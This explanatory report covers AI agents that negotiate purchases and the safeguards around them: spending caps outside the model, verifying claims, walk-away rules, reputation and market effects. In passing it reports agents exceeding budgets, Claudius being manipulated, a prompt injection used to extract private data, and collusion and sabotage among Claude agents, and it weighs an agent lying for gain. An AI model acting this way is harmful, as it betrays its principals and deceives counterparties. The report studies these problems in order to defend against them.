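A principal may not be able to undo a deal, so the most useful check comes before the agent accepts. A simple program outside the model can compare the full price with the principal's limit and block any acceptance above it. Some payment wallets already let users cap what an agent can spend, according to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm. But a cap on payments alone comes too late if the agent has already agreed to buy.

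There is strong evidence that weaker models need this check. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the small model Qwen2.5-7B never exceeded a high budget, but Gilbert + Tobin report that it exceeded medium budgets 18.7 per cent of the time and low ones 20.2 per cent. One buyer's agent with $500 to spend on a phone paid $900. In supply negotiations run by Liang and Xu, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost one side money in 19.2 per cent of cases, compared with 0.6 per cent for mid-tier models and none for flagship models.

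The best models therefore rarely break a limit by accident, but someone may still talk them into breaking one, as the journalists talked Claudius into giving away its stock. A separate program that enforces the limit doesn't read the conversation, so a forged memo can't affect it. None of these studies tested such a program against people trying to bypass it, and it would fail if the model had permission to change the limit.

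A model also can't reveal a limit it doesn't have, so the principal could give it a target of 880 and keep the ceiling of 1,000 in the outside program, which would only approve or block each deal. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, some buyers' agents seem to have treated the ceiling as a fair price, and keeping it from the model may also prevent that.

The case for hiding the limit is moderately strong. Some agents in the same experiments revealed their budgets, and in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, one agent tried to extract private information by hiding instructions to the other model inside a message (prompt injection). But the buyer's agent in Project Deal that announced its $100 budget still got a discount on a bike, and the sellers in *Used Car Salesbots?* did worse when they knew the buyer's limit. Hiding the limit may therefore protect a principal mainly against opponents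 that know how to exploit it.

Factual claims from both sides need to be checked. Before the agent sends "another dealer has quoted 860", a program can look for a saved quote with that figure. When the dealer claims to have another buyer, the agent can ask for proof and give the claim no weight if it gets none. *Verification Required* supports this in a related setting, where speakers largely stopped inventing facts when listeners could check them.

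Such checks work best on claims that can be compared with a record. Judging whether a whole message is misleading is much less reliable. The judges in *Used Car Salesbots?* disagreed about this, so a principal shouldn't rely on one model's verdict that its agent has been honest.

### When to walk away

An agent that never walks away is easy to exploit, but one that leaves after a single odd price will lose honest partners. Suppose a shop buys from an honest supplier every month, and changing costs push the price outside the expected range in one month out of ten. A rule that drops the supplier after one bad month will do so within a year with a probability of

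1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72 per cent.

If the rule requires two bad months in a row, the probability falls to about 10 per cent, and a supplier that overcharges every month lasts only one month longer.

A supplier could still escape that rule by overcharging every other month, so the agent should also track its total gain over the year. When either check fails, the agent can ask for an explanation or get rival quotes before it stops buying. The evidence for a tolerant rule comes almost entirely from simulations of the Aleph mechanism, where strict settings drove away harmless senders. We don't yet know how much tolerance is right for real suppliers.

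### Repeated deals and lasting identities

A widely used agent needs to be hard to predict. Suppose a supplier knows that a shop's limit is between 800 and 1,000, and that the shop's agent accepts every price up to the limit. The supplier can ask 900, then 950 if the agent accepts or 850 if it refuses, then the midpoint of the remaining range. After three deliveries, the supplier has narrowed the limit to a range of 25.

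The agent can vary its opening offers and the size of its concessions at almost no cost. Occasionally refusing a price it could accept hides more, but the shop loses the gain from each delivery refused. If each delivery is worth a gain of 100 to the shop and the agent refuses one acceptable delivery in ten, the refusals must lower the average price of the other nine by more than 11 for the shop to break even. Varying the offers doesn't hide their average, so a company that meets thousands of copies of one agent will still learn roughly how they behave.

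The argument for variation is mostly theoretical. In the simulations, a deceiver profits because it can calculate exactly what its victim will believe, so an agent that is harder to predict should be harder to deceive. No experiment described here has compared a predictable language-model agent with one that varies its behavior over many deals.

Reputation, by contrast, requires a partner to recognise the agent. A seller that makes 40 from a false claim has little to lose if it can open a new account for free. If it must keep the same identity, and the lie loses it ten later deals worth 30 each, it gives up 300. Theory supports this well, but the evidence from language models is thin. In the experiment by Sarker and colleagues, agents remembered whom they distrusted but used this information well only when their instructions explained how.

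A lasting identity doesn't have to reveal the principal's name. Rule 4.1 normally lets a lawyer keep the client's existence secret, and an agent could likewise build a record under a permanent pseudonym. Sellers could still use the pseudonym to track a buyer's habits from one purchase to the next, and agents could build reputations for stubbornness as well as honesty. The technical standards are at an early stage. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* reports that in April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication, announced two working groups on validating and protecting agents' payments.

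### Agents of similar quality

Trades of real goods in Project Deal, the reruns of Project Swap and several laboratory comparisons provide fairly strong evidence that a better model gets its principal a better deal. But equally capable agents can bargain very differently. When Liang and Xu had models negotiate with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's.

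An agent's instructions can matter even more. The same study told each agent how patient to be, and these settings accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the design produced. A shop and its customer could use the same model, and the shop could still do much better by choosing a better setting. Any test of whether two sides are evenly matched would have to cover the whole agent, including its instructions.

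An agent also has to know what its principal wants. In Project Swap, participants chatted with Claude for about five minutes and separately ranked ten books. The agents put 61 per cent of the pairs of books in the same order as their principals did, compared with about 50 per cent for random guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the participants, rather than because they traded badly.

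The company's researchers compare agents with human intermediaries. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. Colliander reports that the researchers think agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether they have understood their client. Such requirements seem more practical than requiring both sides to have equally good agents, since a regulator could set a minimum standard but couldn't easily stop one side from buying a better agent.

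### One purchase with the safeguards

The car buyer would pay at most 1,000, including fees. The dealer would accept 800 plus a registration fee of 25, which it passes on. A second dealer has quoted 930 in writing, including all fees, for an equally good car. The buyer now has no reason to pay the first dealer more than 930, so the outside program lowers the ceiling to that amount. It can lower the ceiling by itself, but only the buyer can raise it. The model gets the quote and a target of 860.

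The agent opens with an offer of 835, picked at random between 820 and 850. The dealer asks 980, claims that someone else has offered 950, and wants to know the most the buyer could pay. The agent declines to answer, as it does for every client, and asks for evidence of the other offer. It gets none, so it doesn't change its plan. After the program has matched the 930 quote to the saved document, the agent mentions it to the dealer. Doing so reveals that the buyer won't pay more than 930, but it also gives the dealer no reason to hold out for a higher price.

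The dealer comes down to 910, and the agent goes up to 860. The dealer's next price is 935. An agent with a strict walk-away rule might leave and buy the other car for 930. This agent asks for an explanation and learns that the dealer has added the registration fee, so from then on it compares only full prices. The dealer finally offers 870 plus the fee, a total of 895. That is below the ceiling, but the buyer has asked to approve anything above 880, so the agent checks with the buyer, who approves it.

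The buyer pays 35 less than the other car would have cost, and the dealer makes 70. An even split would have put the total at 877.50, so a more skilful agent might have saved the buyer another 17.50. The safeguards prevent bad deals but don't guarantee an equal share. Without them, an agent that revealed the 1,000 limit might have accepted 980, leaving the buyer owing 1,005 with the fee.

Honesty may also have cost the buyer money. Suppose the agent could have saved another 20, bringing the total down to 875, by claiming that the other quote was 880. If the dealer had asked to see the quote and ended the talks, the buyer would have paid 930 elsewhere, 35 more than the honest price of 895. On average, the lie saves money if the chance of discovery is below about 36 per cent. A purely selfish buyer would therefore sometimes want to break a ban on false statements, so the ban is more than tactical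 advice. An agent with a lasting identity would have less reason to lie, because it would also risk its reputation in later purchases.

### Could cheaper bargaining help both sides?

Economists have a more hopeful argument, based on the cost of making a deal. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a paper by Peyman Shahidi and Ben Manning of MIT and others, is named after Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that such costs shape how firms and markets are organised. In LaMontagne's account of the paper, agents could make these costs collapse. People could then compare insurance policies, find contractors or negotiate a lease in cases where the effort wasn't worthwhile before.

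Suppose a shop and its supplier would each gain 15 from changing the delivery day, but arranging the change would cost each of them 25 in staff time, so they don't do it. If agents can arrange it for 1 each, both sides end up 14 better off. The experiment by Liang and Xu gives this argument some support, since agents reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and achieved 95.4 per cent of the possible surplus. They took about three rounds where theory predicts 1.25, and under the study's assumed cost of delay, this wasted between 21 and 34 per cent of the surplus. The real cost of delay could be much smaller for software that exchanges offers in seconds.

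Haggling over price alone doesn't create such gains, except when it leads to a sale that wouldn't otherwise happen. Suppose every customer of a phone company pays 500 a year, and half of them get agents that negotiate 50 off. If the company raises its list price to 525 to earn the same as before, customers with agents pay 475 and everyone else pays 525. In Colliander's account, Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School points out that agents could give negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative, but could widen the gap if the best agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

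In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a similar trade-off for whole markets of agents. They expect such markets to emerge unplanned and to be highly "permeable", meaning closely connected to the human economy. These markets could bring unprecedented coordination, but also greater inequality and the risk that failures among agents spread to everyone else. They suggest designing some markets deliberately, for example by using auctions to share out resources fairly.

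Agents that behave acceptably alone can also cause trouble in groups. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. In a price market, collusion could mean that sellers' agents learn to keep prices high together. Even an excellent agent would then be unable to find its customer a better price, and none of the safeguards for a single purchase would reveal the collusion.

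Who supplies the agent also affects whether consumers benefit. *The Coasean Singularity?* compares an agent supplied by a shopping platform to rented bowling shoes, which are convenient and made for the place that lends them. Such an agent may never suggest a competitor's product. A "bring-your-own" agent works for its user on any site that lets it in. In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon, after Amazon alleged that the agent had entered without permission.

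A car dealer could similarly decide which prices an outside agent may see and on what terms to deal with it, as Kern (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets a party refuse to deal electronically, even if it has dealt that way before, though other laws may limit that right. A legislature could require businesses that haggle with customers to haggle with their agents on the same terms. Some businesses would probably respond by charging everyone a fixed price, but then people without a good agent would at least pay no more than anyone else.
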